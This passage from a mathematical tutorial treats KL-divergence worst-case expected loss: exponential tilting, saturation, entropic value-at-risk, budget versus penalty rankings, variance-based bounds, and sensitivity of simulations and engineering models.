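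Inverting the calculation gives the highest measured error rate that keeps the worst case within a target. Hu and Hong tabulate this rate for several radii. With a radius of 0.1 nats, the error rate under $P$ must be at most 1.66% to keep the worst-case rate within 10%, and at most 0.27% to keep it within 5%. With a radius of 0.01 nats, the limit for the 5% target is 2.5%.

For a Gaussian loss with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the logarithm of the exponential average is a quadratic in $1/\beta$:

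$$h(\beta)=\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}+\beta\rho.$$

The minimum is at $\beta=\sigma/\sqrt{2\rho}$, where $h=\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}$. Tilting a Gaussian shifts its mean without changing its variance, so the worst case is a Gaussian with mean $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\rho=0.1$, the mean rises by 0.447 standard deviations. Hu and Hong confirm this by considering only Gaussian distributions but letting both the mean and the covariance vary. Changing the covariance uses up divergence without raising the expected loss, so the worst case keeps the original covariance.

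Tilting an exponential loss with mean 1 gives another exponential loss with a higher mean $m$. Setting its divergence from $P$, known from the previous section, equal to the radius gives

$$m-1-\log m=\rho.$$

For $\rho=0.1$ the larger root is $m=1.516$, with $\beta=2.94$. The smaller root, 0.617, is the lowest mean of any distribution in the ball. The closed-form solution requires the Lambert function, the inverse of $we^w$. *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* (2024) derives such formulas for the exponential and several other distributions.

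| Radius ρ (nats) | Error rate of the 5% classifier | Gaussian loss with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 | Exponential loss with mean 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.4% | 1.141 | 1.148 |
| 0.1 | 17.3% | 1.447 | 1.516 |
| 1 | 55.6% | 2.414 | 3.146 |
| 3 | 100% | 3.449 | 5.749 |

The last two columns start close together because both losses have the same mean and standard deviation. They then separate because the exponential distribution has a heavier upper tail.

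Csiszár and Breuer (2015), in *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models*, prove that any distribution in the ball with nearly the worst expected loss must be close to the worst-case distribution. For KL balls, their result follows from the identity above: if the expected loss of some $Q$ in the ball is within $\varepsilon$ of the worst case, then $D(Q\|P_{1/\beta})\le\varepsilon/\beta$ at the optimal $\beta$. For the classifier, any distribution in the ball with an error rate of at least 16.3% is within 0.014 nats of the worst one.

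### Saturation

The classifier's worst-case error rate of 100% at 3 nats is an example of saturation. Suppose $P$ puts probability $\kappa$ on the highest possible loss. Conditioning $P$ on that loss gives a distribution whose density ratio is $1/\kappa$ there and 0 elsewhere, so its divergence is $\log(1/\kappa)$. Once the radius reaches this value, the ball contains this distribution, and a larger radius cannot increase the worst-case expected loss. For an error rate of 5%, saturation begins at $\log20=2.996$ nats.

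As $\beta$ falls to zero, the tilted distribution approaches the conditioned one, so the slope of the dual objective $h$ approaches $\rho-\log(1/\kappa)$. If this limit is nonnegative, $h$ increases over its whole range and is minimized at $\beta=0$. Hu and Hong prove that the optimal $\beta$ is zero exactly when the highest loss is finite, has positive probability $\kappa$, and satisfies $\rho\ge\log(1/\kappa)$. When $\rho>\log(1/\kappa)$, part of the budget may remain unused and the worst case need not be unique. With several misclassified data points, for example, weight can move between them without changing the 100% error rate.

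The worst-case expected loss usually reaches its maximum at a KL budget well below the one needed to include every possible reweighting. Kocuk (2020) shows in *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* that the largest possible divergence from a reference distribution on finitely many points is the logarithm of 1 over the smallest probability. For 1,000 equally likely points, this is 6.9 nats. If the classifier errs on 50 of them, its worst-case error rate reaches 100% at a budget of 3.0 nats.

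Bounded losses do not always saturate. If the loss is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then $\kappa=0$, and the worst-case risk increases toward 1 as the radius grows but never reaches it. At 3 nats, the risk is 0.982.

### A finite supremum that no distribution attains

The budget equation can also fail to have a solution when the loss is unbounded. Suppose the loss has a density proportional to $e^{-x}/x^3$ for $x\ge1$. Its mean under $P$ is 1.354. Tilting by $\lambda=1$ cancels the factor $e^{-x}$ and leaves the density $2/x^3$, which has a finite mean of 2. Any larger tilt makes the exponential average infinite. The calculation at $\lambda=1$ gives

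$$\psi(1)=\log\frac{1/2}{0.1097}=1.517,\qquad D(P_1\|P)=2-1.517=0.483.$$

For radii up to 0.483 nats, the worst case is a tilted distribution as before. For a larger radius, no tilted distribution has a KL divergence equal to the radius. The function $h$ is infinite for $\beta<1$ and, at these radii, increases from $\beta=1$ onwards, so its minimum is $h(1)=\rho+1.517$. At a radius of 1 nat, the minimum is 2.517.

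No distribution in the ball has this expected loss. By the identity for $h(\beta)-E_Q[\ell]$, only $P_1$ could have it, and the mean of $P_1$ is 2. But other distributions come arbitrarily close. One way to construct them is to start from $P_1$ and move as much weight into its tail beyond some threshold as the budget of 1 nat allows. The expected loss is then 2.495 with a threshold of 10, 2.511 with 100, and 2.516 with 1,000. At the threshold of 100, only 0.26% of the weight moves, but the average loss beyond the threshold is 200.

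Breuer and Csiszár prove a general result. If $\psi$ and its slope are finite at the largest usable tilt $\lambda_{\max}$, and the radius $\rho$ exceeds the divergence at that tilt, then the supremum is $(\rho+\psi(\lambda_{\max}))/\lambda_{\max}$ and no distribution attains it. Their argument also closes a gap in Hu and Hong's proof of strong duality, which sets the slope of $h$ to zero whenever the optimal $\beta$ is positive. In this example, the optimal $\beta$ is 1, but the slope to its right is $\rho-0.483$. The theorem still holds because the supremum equals the minimum of $h$.

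In this example the nearly worst distributions cluster around $P_1$, as Csiszár and Breuer's result requires. The one with threshold 100 is only 0.006 nats from $P_1$, yet its mean is higher by half a unit. A small KL divergence from $P_1$ does not guarantee a similar mean, because the tail of $P_1$ decays only like a power. (If $P$ itself has such a tail, the worst-case risk is infinite for every positive radius.)

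### Entropic value-at-risk

The KL worst-case risk has another name in finance. Amir Ahmadi-Javid introduced it as entropic value-at-risk in *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012), starting from a question about a single distribution. Value-at-risk at confidence level $\alpha$ is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most $1-\alpha$. Chernoff's inequality bounds that probability:

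$$P(\ell\ge a)\le e^{\psi(\lambda)-\lambda a}\qquad\text{for every }\lambda>0.$$

Setting the right side equal to $1-\alpha$ and solving for $a$ gives

$$a=\frac{\psi(\lambda)+\log\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}{\lambda}.$$

This is the shift bound with $\rho=\log\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$. The lowest such $a$ is the entropic value-at-risk, so it equals $R(\rho)$. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) gives the equivalent maximisation over density ratios. Delbaen (2015), in *Remark on the Paper "Entropic Value-at-Risk"*, describes the measure as an optimum over entropic utilities, each shifted by a term that depends on the level. For losses, this optimum is the minimum over $\beta$ of the entropic risk plus $\beta\rho$.

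The same number is an upper bound on the conditional value-at-risk, or expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst $1-\alpha$ share of cases. Restricting a continuous loss to its worst 5% of cases gives a distribution whose divergence from the original is exactly $\log20$ nats. This distribution is in the ball, so its mean cannot exceed the worst-case mean. For the exponential loss with mean 1 at the 95% level, value-at-risk is 3.00, conditional value-at-risk is 4.00 and entropic value-at-risk is 5.74.

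Ahmadi-Javid's original proof of the dual applied to bounded losses. *Addendum to: Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012) extends it to all losses whose moment-generating function is finite everywhere, a condition that excludes the exponential loss. Hu and Hong's duality theorem also covers the exponential loss, because it requires the moment-generating function to be finite only at some positive tilt.

A single exponential tilt maximizes the mean loss within a KL budget, but other objectives and constraints can give worst cases of a different form. For example, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions or Quantiles?*, hold the mean fixed and maximize expected shortfall in a KL ball around an exponential or Gaussian reference. The density ratio of their worst case has two pieces.

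The link to confidence levels is exact, but it is a poor guide to how much shift to expect. A level of 95% corresponds to 3.0 nats, which is enough to raise the 5% classifier's worst-case error to 100%, while 0.1 nats corresponds to a level of only 9.5%. Breuer and Csiszár raise a related objection to expected shortfall as a measure of model error. It equals the highest expected loss over a set of alternative distributions, and some of these are so far from $P$ that estimation or specification errors could hardly explain them.

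### Model risk and economic preferences

Breuer and Csiszár study how wrong a bank's risk figures can be if its estimated distribution of prices and interest rates is wrong. They define a portfolio's distribution model risk as the highest expected loss over all distributions within a chosen divergence of the estimated one. They work with payoffs instead of losses, so their worst case is a minimum expected payoff and their tilt is negative. They point out that the constrained problem is the inverse of maximum-entropy inference, which fixes the expected value and takes the information projection of $P$. In regular cases, the same tilted distribution solves both problems.

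$P$ can also be a posterior distribution over model parameters. In *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models*, Papamichalis, Ruane and colleagues (2026) draw the ball around such a posterior and compute the highest posterior expected loss within it by tilting samples from the posterior.

In economics, Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed both the penalised and the constrained problem to describe a decision-maker who distrusts her model. Under constraint preferences, she judges each plan by its lowest expected utility over all models whose relative entropy to her own is within a fixed limit. Under multiplier preferences, she considers all models but adds a penalty proportional to their relative entropy before taking the minimum, with a coefficient usually written $\theta$ and written $\beta$ here. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues,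 2006) extends the analysis to processes that unfold over time and relates it to max–min expected utility, an older theory in which people hold several priors and judge each option by its lowest expected utility under any of them.

*The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) traces multiplier preferences to Hansen and Sargent (2001) and the axioms for these preferences to Tomasz Strzalecki (2011). Those axioms characterise the penalised form, but they do not show that KL divergence is the right measure of a shift in data. Breuer and Csiszár remark that there was no axiomatic result favouring KL divergence for either risk measurement or preferences under ambiguity.

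### A fixed price and a fixed budget rank models differently

For a single model, fixing the penalty coefficient $\beta$ or the budget $\rho$ makes little difference. Except in the saturated and unattained cases, each radius $\rho$ has its own temperature $\beta$, and both problems lead to the same tilted distribution. Fixing $\beta$ also takes less computation because, as Csiszár and Breuer note, the penalised problem needs the log-moment generating function at only one point.

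But the matching temperature depends on the loss, and two models have different losses on the same data. Suppose models A and B both have Gaussian losses. A radius of 0.125 nats gives $\sqrt{2\rho}=0.5$, so the matching temperature for model A is $2/0.5=4$.

| Model | Mean loss under P | Standard deviation | Worst-case risk, ρ = 0.125 | Entropic risk, β = 4 | Divergence of the tilted distribution, β = 4 |
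|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.125 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.005 |

B is better under a fixed budget, but A is better under a fixed penalty coefficient. The ranking reverses because, at $\beta=4$, the penalised problem tests A against a shift of 0.125 nats but B against one of only 0.005 nats (last column). B's loss varies so little that tilting the distribution further would raise the expected loss by less than the added penalty. Adding $\beta\rho=0.5$ to both entropic risks does not restore the fixed-budget ranking, since it gives the exact worst case for A, 2.00, but only a loose bound of 2.12 for B.

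Hansen and Sargent's slides *Constraint and Multiplier Preferences* (2016) explain that a budget determines a set of probability models that does not depend on the plan under evaluation, whereas a multiplier determines only the penalty. To find which of two classifiers would do better if the future data may follow any distribution within 0.1 nats of the test data, one should therefore fix $\rho$ and compute a separate $\beta$ for each.

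*Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) calls the two kinds of preference observationally equivalent although they order alternatives differently. Both can be true because an observer sees only the chosen option. In the example, B has the lower worst-case risk, and its matching temperature is $0.4/0.5=0.8$. At that temperature, B also has the lower entropic risk, 1.7 against 3.5. In general, the model with the lowest worst-case risk under a budget also has the lowest entropic risk at its matching temperature, provided that temperature is positive. This is because the bound $h$ for any other model at that temperature is at least that model's own worst-case risk, which is no lower than the best model's. The best model therefore still ranks first, but the order of the others can change.

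A budget and a penalty can even lead to different choices when no positive penalty coefficient $\beta$ matches the budget. *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026) compares investors who have a KL budget with investors who have a KL penalty. It finds that matched investors hold the same portfolio, but only an investor with a budget ever declines to trade at all. This can happen with a Gaussian bet in which a stake $s$ has an expected gain of $s\mu$ and a standard deviation of $s\sigma$. The budget lowers the bet's value to $s(\mu-\sigma\sqrt{2\rho})$, which is negative for every positive stake when $\mu<\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}$. The penalty lowers it to $s\mu-s^2\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is positive for a small enough positive stake whenever $\mu$ is positive.

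The temperature $\beta$ must change with the unit of loss, but a KL radius in nats need not. Doubling a loss doubles its worst-case risk at a fixed radius, because the ball stays the same. For the exponential loss, $R(0.1)$ rises from 1.516 to 3.032. The entropic risk at $\beta=2$ rises from 1.386 to infinity, because the doubled loss has no finite exponential average at that temperature.

For fixed $\beta$, ranking models by entropic risk is the same as ranking them by $E_P[e^{\ell/\beta}]$, their average exponentiated loss on the reference distribution. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) uses this equivalence to apply standard methods for correctly specified models to estimators that must allow for misspecification. For the zero-one loss, the average is $1+p(e^{1/\beta}-1)$, where $p$ is the error rate under $P$, so every $\beta$ ranks classifiers by their ordinary error rate.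 Hu and Hong show that every radius also gives this ranking until saturation, when all the classifiers have a worst-case error rate of 100%.

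## Bounds from the variance or range of the loss

Computing the exact worst case requires the log-moment generating function of the loss, which depends on the whole distribution of the loss under $P$. Often we know only the average loss, perhaps its variance, and perhaps its highest and lowest possible values. We could estimate the function from a sample, but Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2017), in *How biased is your model?*, warn that the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the tilt, and a larger radius requires a larger tilt. They replace the function with an upper bound that needs only the simpler quantities.

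Let $\varphi$ be the log-moment generating function of the loss measured from its mean:

$$\varphi(\lambda)=\log E_P\!\left[e^{\lambda(\ell-E_P[\ell])}\right]=\psi(\lambda)-\lambda E_P[\ell].$$

Subtracting $E_P[\ell]$ from both sides of the shift bound gives, for every $Q$ in the ball and every $\lambda>0$,

$$E_Q[\ell]-E_P[\ell]\le\frac{\rho+\varphi(\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

If $\varphi(\lambda)\le g(\lambda)$ for some simpler function $g$, the inequality still holds with $g$ in place of $\varphi$, and we can minimise over $\lambda$ as before. Each bound below uses a different $g$. Both $\varphi$ and its slope are zero at $\lambda=0$, and the second derivative of $\varphi$, like that of $\psi$, is the variance of the loss under $P_\lambda$. An upper bound on that variance therefore gives an upper bound on $\varphi$.

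### Sub-Gaussian losses and losses with a known range

A loss is sub-Gaussian under $P$ with constant $\sigma^2$ if $\varphi(\lambda)\le\sigma^2\lambda^2/2$ for every real $\lambda$. The right side is what $\varphi$ would be for a Gaussian loss with variance $\sigma^2$. The expression to minimise is then $\rho/\lambda+\sigma^2\lambda/2$. The best tilt is $\lambda=\sqrt{2\rho}/\sigma$, and the result is

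$$E_Q[\ell]\le E_P[\ell]+\sqrt{2\sigma^2\rho}.$$

For a Gaussian loss this is the exact worst case. For other losses, $\sigma^2$ is at least the variance and can be several times larger.

A loss that always lies between $a$ and $b$ has a variance of at most $(b-a)^2/4$ under any distribution, including every tilted one. Integrating twice gives $\varphi(\lambda)\le(b-a)^2\lambda^2/8$, which is Hoeffding's lemma, so the loss is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma=(b-a)/2$. For a loss in $[0,1]$ the bound on the increase is $\sqrt{\rho/2}$. At a radius of 0.1 nats this is 22.4 percentage points, which takes the 5% classifier to 27.4%. (Gourgoulias and colleagues print the range bound as $(b-a)\sqrt{2\rho}$, twice what their own sub-Gaussian formula gives.)

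The same bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance between $Q$ and $P$ to at most $\sqrt{D(Q\|P)/2}$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $Q$ and $P$ assign to any one event, and the expected value of a loss in $[0,1]$ cannot change by more than that. Conversely, the range bound implies Pinsker's inequality, because the indicator of any event is a loss with values 0 and 1. At 2 nats or more, the bound allows an increase of at least 1 and is useless, although the exact worst-case error rate for the 5% classifier at 2 nats is only 82%.

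### Which losses have a square-root bound

Could a bound of the form $\sqrt{2\sigma^2D}$ hold for some loss that is not sub-Gaussian? Suppose that

$$\left|E_Q[\ell]-E_P[\ell]\right|\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2D(Q\|P)}\qquad\text{for every }Q.$$

The right side is the minimum over $\lambda>0$ of $D(Q\|P)/\lambda+\sigma^2\lambda/2$. So for every $\lambda>0$ and every $Q$,

$$\lambda\left(E_Q[\ell]-E_P[\ell]\right)-D(Q\|P)\le\frac{\sigma^2\lambda^2}{2}.$$

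The supremum of the left side over $Q$ is $\varphi(\lambda)$, by the Gibbs formula. Repeating the argument with $-\ell$ covers negative $\lambda$, so the loss must be sub-Gaussian with the same constant. Sergey Bobkov and Friedrich Götze proved a more general form of this equivalence in 1999, for a class of functions at once.

The drawback of the equivalence is that one constant has to work for every $Q$, however distant. For the 5% coin the smallest valid $\sigma^2$ is 0.153, more than three times the variance of 0.0475. It has to be this large to cover the shift from a 5% coin to a 95% coin, which has a KL divergence of 2.65 nats. The sub-Gaussian bound is exact for that shift but loose at 0.1 nats, where it gives 22.5%.

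An exponentially distributed loss has no square-root bound, because its log-moment generating function becomes infinite at a finite tilt and its worst-case mean eventually grows about as fast as the radius $\rho$. Gourgoulias and colleagues make the same point about the Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential. Such losses need a bound with a term proportional to $\rho$.

### Adding the mean or the variance

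The range bound ignores where the mean lies within the range. For a loss in $[0,1]$ with mean $m$, we can do better at no cost. The function $e^{\lambda x}$ is convex, so between 0 and 1 it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, $1-x+xe^\lambda$. Averaging gives

$$E_P[e^{\lambda\ell}]\le1-m+me^\lambda,$$

and the right side is the exponential average of a coin that comes up "error" with probability $m$. No loss in $[0,1]$ with a mean of 5% can therefore have a higher worst case than the 5% classifier. This is already the best possible bound if the mean and range are all we have. It lacks a closed formula, but a computer solves it instantly: the bound is the error rate above $m$ at which the divergence between the two coins equals $\rho$.

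The variance helps further when it is smaller than the coin's $m(1-m)$. Let $V$ be the variance and let $b$ be the most by which the loss can exceed its mean. Because $(e^u-1-u)/u^2$ increases with $u$, every deviation $x=\ell-E_P[\ell]$ satisfies

$$e^{\lambda x}\le1+\lambda x+\frac{x^2}{b^2}\left(e^{\lambda b}-1-\lambda b\right).$$

The average of $x$ is 0 and that of $x^2$ is $V$. Taking averages, then using $\log(1+u)\le u$ and comparing the power series of $e^u-1-u$ with $u^2/(2(1-u/3))$, we get

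$$\varphi(\lambda)\le\frac{V\lambda^2}{2(1-c\lambda)}\quad\text{for }0<\lambda<\frac1c,\qquad c=\frac b3.$$

This inequality is a Bernstein condition, and some unbounded losses also satisfy it for a suitable $c$. Substituting it into the shift bound and minimising, with the best tilt at $1/\lambda=c+\sqrt{V/(2\rho)}$, gives

$$E_Q[\ell]\le E_P[\ell]+\sqrt{2V\rho}+c\rho.$$

For the 5% classifier, $V=0.0475$ and $b=0.95$. At 0.1 nats the two terms add 9.7 and 3.2 percentage points, so the bound is 17.9%. The exponential loss with mean 1 satisfies the condition with $V=c=1$, so its worst-case mean is at most $1+\sqrt{2\rho}+\rho$. At 0.1 nats this bound is 1.547, and the exact value is 1.516.

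Now take a loss in $[0,1]$ that also has a mean of 5% but a standard deviation of only 0.05. At 0.1 nats, the mean and range alone still give a bound of 17.3%, while the Bernstein bound is 10.4%. Stopping one step earlier in the derivation gives slightly lower bounds that have no closed formula. Gourgoulias and colleagues use Bennett's inequality, which replaces the loss with a two-valued one that has the same mean, variance and maximum, and gives 9.5% here.

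### The small-radius expansion

For a very small radius the worst case depends on the loss only through its mean and variance. Near $\lambda=0$,

$$\varphi(\lambda)=\frac{V\lambda^2}{2}+\frac{\kappa_3\lambda^3}{6}+\cdots,$$

where $\kappa_3=E_P[(\ell-E_P[\ell])^3]$ is the third cumulant, positive when the loss has its longer tail on the high side. The budget equation $\lambda\psi'(\lambda)-\psi(\lambda)=\rho$ becomes $V\lambda^2/2+\kappa_3\lambda^3/3+\cdots=\rho$, so to first order the tilt is $\sqrt{2\rho/V}$. Putting the solution into $\psi'(\lambda)$, the mean of the tilted distribution, gives

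$$R(\rho)=E_P[\ell]+\sqrt{2\rho V}+\frac{\kappa_3}{3V}\,\rho+O(\rho^{3/2}).$$

Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, proves this for any non-constant loss whose exponential average is finite for small positive and negative tilts. The lowest expected loss in the ball has the same expansion with a minus sign on the square root. For the 5% classifier at 0.01 nats, the two expansions give a lowest error rate of 2.2% and a highest of 8.4%, both correct to one decimal place.

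People often keep only the first two terms, $E_P[\ell]+\sqrt{2\rho V}$. This looks like the sub-Gaussian bound with the variance in place of $\sigma^2$, but it is only an approximation, and the true worst case exceeds it at small enough radii when $\kappa_3$ is positive. If the loss has a finite variance but a power-law tail, the formula gives a finite number at every positive radius while the true worst case is infinite. The formula can also overestimate the worst case. For a classifier with a 95% error rate, it gives 104.7% at 0.1 nats, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 100%.

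### Comparing the formulas on one classifier

| Formula | Guaranteed upper bound? | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact worst case | Yes | 8.4% | 17.3% | 55.6% |
| Bernstein | Yes | 8.4% | 17.9% | 67.5% |
| Sub-Gaussian, smallest valid σ² | Yes | 10.5% | 22.5% | 60.3% |
| Range | Yes | 12.1% | 27.4% | 75.7% |
| Expansion, first two terms | No | 8.1% | 14.7% | 35.8% |
| Expansion with the third-cumulant term | No | 8.4% | 17.7% | 65.8% |

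The two estimates differ from the exact worst case mostly because of how they treat the variance of the loss along the path of tilts. At an error rate of $q$ the variance is $q(1-q)$, so as the tilt raises the error rate from 5% to 17.3%, the variance triples from 0.0475 to 0.143. The two-term expansion keeps the variance at 0.0475 throughout and is 2.6 points too low. The range bound uses 0.25, the variance of a fair coin, and is 10 points too high. For a classifier that errs half the time, the range bound at 0.1 nats is 72.4%, close to the exact worst case of 72.0%.

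The variance implied by the Bernstein condition starts at the correct value but grows too fast as the tilt increases. At the best tilt for that bound, the second derivative of the condition's right side is 0.213, whereas the actual variance is 0.131. The excess builds up gradually, so the bound is only 0.6 points too high at 0.1 nats, but it is 12 points too high at 1 nat, where the sub-Gaussian bound is better. Adding the third-cumulant term to the expansion removes most of its error at small radii but overshoots at larger ones, where the omitted terms are no longer small.

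We don't really need these formulas for the zero-one loss, since the error rate determines its whole distribution. They are useful for losses where we have a reliable variance or range and little else. The table suggests using the Bernstein bound at small radii if the variance is available.

### Sensitivity of simulations

Lam's main subject is the simulation of systems such as queues, where the outcome depends on a long series of random inputs. Let $h(X_1,\dots,X_T)$ be the cost of one run, with independent inputs that all come from $P$. If the true input distribution is some $Q$ within $\rho$ of $P$, how much can the expected cost change? The dual from the previous section no longer applies, because all $T$ inputs must stay independent with the same distribution $Q$, and this makes the problem non-convex. Lam shows that at small radii the worst density ratio is still an exponential tilt,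 but of a function that itself depends on the ratio. The first-order answer avoids solving for it:

$$E_P[h]+\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(g(X))},\qquad g(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}E_P[h\mid X_t=x].$$

The function $g$ adds up the effect of fixing each input in turn at $x$, and its variance can be estimated by simulation.

One of Lam's examples is a queue with one to five servers, in which customers arrive at 0.7 times the rate at which the servers can work. The cost is the probability that the 100th customer waits longer than one average service time. The model takes service times to be exponential, and the question is how much that assumption matters:

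| Servers | Probability under the model | First-order coefficient | Coefficient relative to the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.519 | 1.685 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 1.446 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 0.084 | 0.957 | 11.5 |

The coefficient multiplies $\sqrt\rho$. At a radius of 0.005 nats, which Lam equates with an error of about 10% in the service rate, the probability rises from 0.519 to about 0.64 with one server, an increase of 23%, and from 0.084 to about 0.15 with five, an increase of 80%. In a second queue, with gamma-distributed arrivals and uniform service times, a wrong model also had a larger relative effect when long waits were rarer.

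Treating the whole run as a single data point would give a much looser estimate. The divergence between two series of 100 independent service times is 100 times the divergence for one service time, so it is 0.5 nats here. With one server, the two-term expansion would then allow an increase of 0.50 instead of 0.12. That calculation also covers shifts that make the service times depend on one another.

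As a check, Lam simulated the one-server queue with six sequences of alternative service-time distributions: exponentials with other rates, gamma distributions and mixtures of exponentials. Up to 0.005 nats, all the results appeared to lie within the first-order limits. The sequences that kept the average service time fixed gave results much closer to the original model's. With slower exponential service, the standard formula for a long-running one-server queue gives a probability of about 0.63 at 0.005 nats, close to the upper limit of about 0.64. The upper limit therefore cannot be far above the true worst case at that radius, although a distribution outside the six sequences could still exceed it.

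Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL*, apply the two-term expansion to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial which action to take in each state. To guard against a wrong model, the program should value an action by the worst expected value of the next state over a KL ball, but single-sample estimates of it are biased. Wang and Zhang replace it with the mean minus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations, which the program can compute from running averages of the value and its square. Updating these averages takes only one new sample per state and action at each step.

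They also show that the approximation's error is at most $\gamma\rho/(1-\gamma)$ times the gap between the highest and lowest approximate values, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is the weight on the next step's value. The proof requires $\gamma(1+\sqrt{2\rho})<1$. With $\gamma=0.9$, this limits the radius $\rho$ to about 0.006 nats, and at 0.005 nats the error is at most 4.5% of that gap.

The coefficient $\sqrt{2V}$ can become very large. Papamichalis and colleagues study decisions that depend on how easily a network breaks apart when it loses nodes. As the network approaches the point of fragmentation, the first-order term for squared loss grows like the inverse fourth power of the distance to that point, so a tiny KL radius can change the expected loss considerably.

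If the loss is instead constant under $P$, the coefficient is zero. *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (2020) notes that Lam's results do not cover a $P$ concentrated on a single point. A KL ball around such a $P$ contains only $P$. A ball in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, also contains distributions on nearby points, so the sensitivity is the slope of the loss.

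### Uncertainty bounds for physical and engineering models

In 2013, Kamaljit Chowdhary and Paul Dupuis applied the shift bound to uncertainty quantification, the study of errors in scientific models. Here $P$ is the model a scientist computes with, $Q$ is the unknown true model, and any quantity of interest can replace the loss. In *Path-space information bounds for uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of stochastic dynamics* (2015), Dupuis, Markos Katsoulakis and others extended the bound to random processes that run over time, using the relative entropy rate, which is the divergence per unit of time. They call the minimum of $(D(Q\|P)+\varphi(\lambda))/\lambda$ over $\lambda$ a goal-oriented divergence, because it depends on both the quantity of interest and the two models.

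These bounds scale better to large systems than Pinsker's inequality does. Suppose 1,000 independent losses in $[0,1]$ each have their distribution shifted by a KL divergence of 0.1 nats. The joint distributions are then 100 nats apart, so Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the expected average loss only to $\sqrt{50}\approx7.1$, which is uninformative because the average lies between 0 and 1. But the average is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma^2=1/4000$, which gives a bound of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\cdot100}\approx0.224$, the same as for a single loss. Gourgoulias and colleagues extend this result to statistics that are not simple averages, such as the sample variance, provided that each of the $n$ observations changes the statistic by an amount of order $1/n$ at most.

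In their engineering example, Gourgoulias and colleagues fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for lifetimes, to the lifetimes of 12 lithium batteries, which ranged from 637 to 1,520 in the test data. They ask how far off the probability of failure before a given time could be if the true distribution is within 0.1 or 0.01 nats of the fitted one. Failure before a given time is a zero-one loss, so the bound from mean and range is exact. Under the fitted distribution, a battery has a 5% chance of failing before 493. Within 0.1 nats, that chance can be anything from 0 to 17.3%, the same upper limit as for the classifier. They also tried a smooth approximation to the zero-one loss, estimating only its mean, and the resulting bounds almost matched the exact ones.

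A second example is the Ising model of magnetism, here a chain of 100 sites whose spins point up (+1) or down (−1) and tend to align with their neighbours. The quantity of interest is the average of three adjacent spins. A defect at one site changes the divergence by an amount that does not grow with the length of the chain, so a single radius can cover defects anywhere. At radii of 0.05 and 0.5 nats, the bound that uses the variance was close to the one that uses only the mean and range. Without an external magnetic field, the variance of the three-spin average is about 0.80, and the largest possible variance for a quantity between −1 and 1 is 1, so estimating the variance improves the bound only slightly.

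## Exact formulas for the change in loss, and bounds for learned models

The bounds so far are upper bounds on the risk after a shift. The change in risk also has an exact expression in terms of KL divergences to a reference distribution and to its tilted version. Zou and colleagues derive it in their conference paper, where the tilted distribution that solves the constrained problem is called the "worst-case data-generating probability measure". *The Worst-Case Data-Generating Probability Measure in Statistical Learning* (Zou, Perlaza and colleagues, 2024), a journal article, extends the work and states the conditions more carefully. Both papers also cover models learned from data, where the training sample adds its own error.

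### The change in risk as a sum of divergences

Fix a model and a temperature $\beta$, and let $P^*$ be $P$ tilted by $\ell/\beta$. Rearranging the gap identity gives

$$E_Q[\ell]=\beta\,\psi(1/\beta)+\beta\left(D(Q\|P)-D(Q\|P^*)\right),$$

so the risk under $Q$ is the entropic risk plus $\beta$ times the amount by which $Q$ is closer to $P^*$ than to $P$. Writing the same equation for $Q=P^*$ and subtracting gives Theorem 5.1 of the conference paper:

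$$E_Q[\ell]-E_{P^*}[\ell]=\beta\left(D(Q\|P)-D(Q\|P^*)-D(P^*\|P)\right).$$

For the classifier with a 5% error rate and a radius of 0.1 nats, the worst case $P^*$ has an error rate of 17.3% at $\beta=0.725$. Let $Q$ have an error rate of 10%. The left side is $0.10-0.173=-0.073$. The three divergences on the right are 0.0207, 0.0213 and 0.0999, so the right side is $0.725\times(0.0207-0.0213-0.0999)=-0.073$, which equals the left side.

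With $Q=P$, the formula gives the full distance between the measured risk and the worst case:

$$E_{P^*}[\ell]-E_P[\ell]=\beta\left(D(P^*\|P)+D(P\|P^*)\right).$$

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence. For the classifier it is $0.0999+0.0696$ nats, and multiplying by 0.725 gives the increase of 12.3 percentage points.

Neither distribution has to be the worst case. For any $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ that are absolutely continuous with respect to $P$,

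$$E_{Q_1}[\ell]-E_{Q_2}[\ell]=\beta\left(D(Q_1\|P)-D(Q_1\|P^*)-D(Q_2\|P)+D(Q_2\|P^*)\right).$$

If $Q_1$ has an error rate of 25%, $Q_2$ has an error rate of 10%, and $P$ is the 5% coin, the bracket is 0.207 at $\beta=0.725$ and 0.150 at $\beta=1$. In both cases, multiplying the bracket by $\beta$ gives the difference of 15 percentage points. One can also replace $P$ with any other reference that satisfies the condition. Zou and colleagues present this freedom as a strength because it yields many closed-form expressions for the same quantity.

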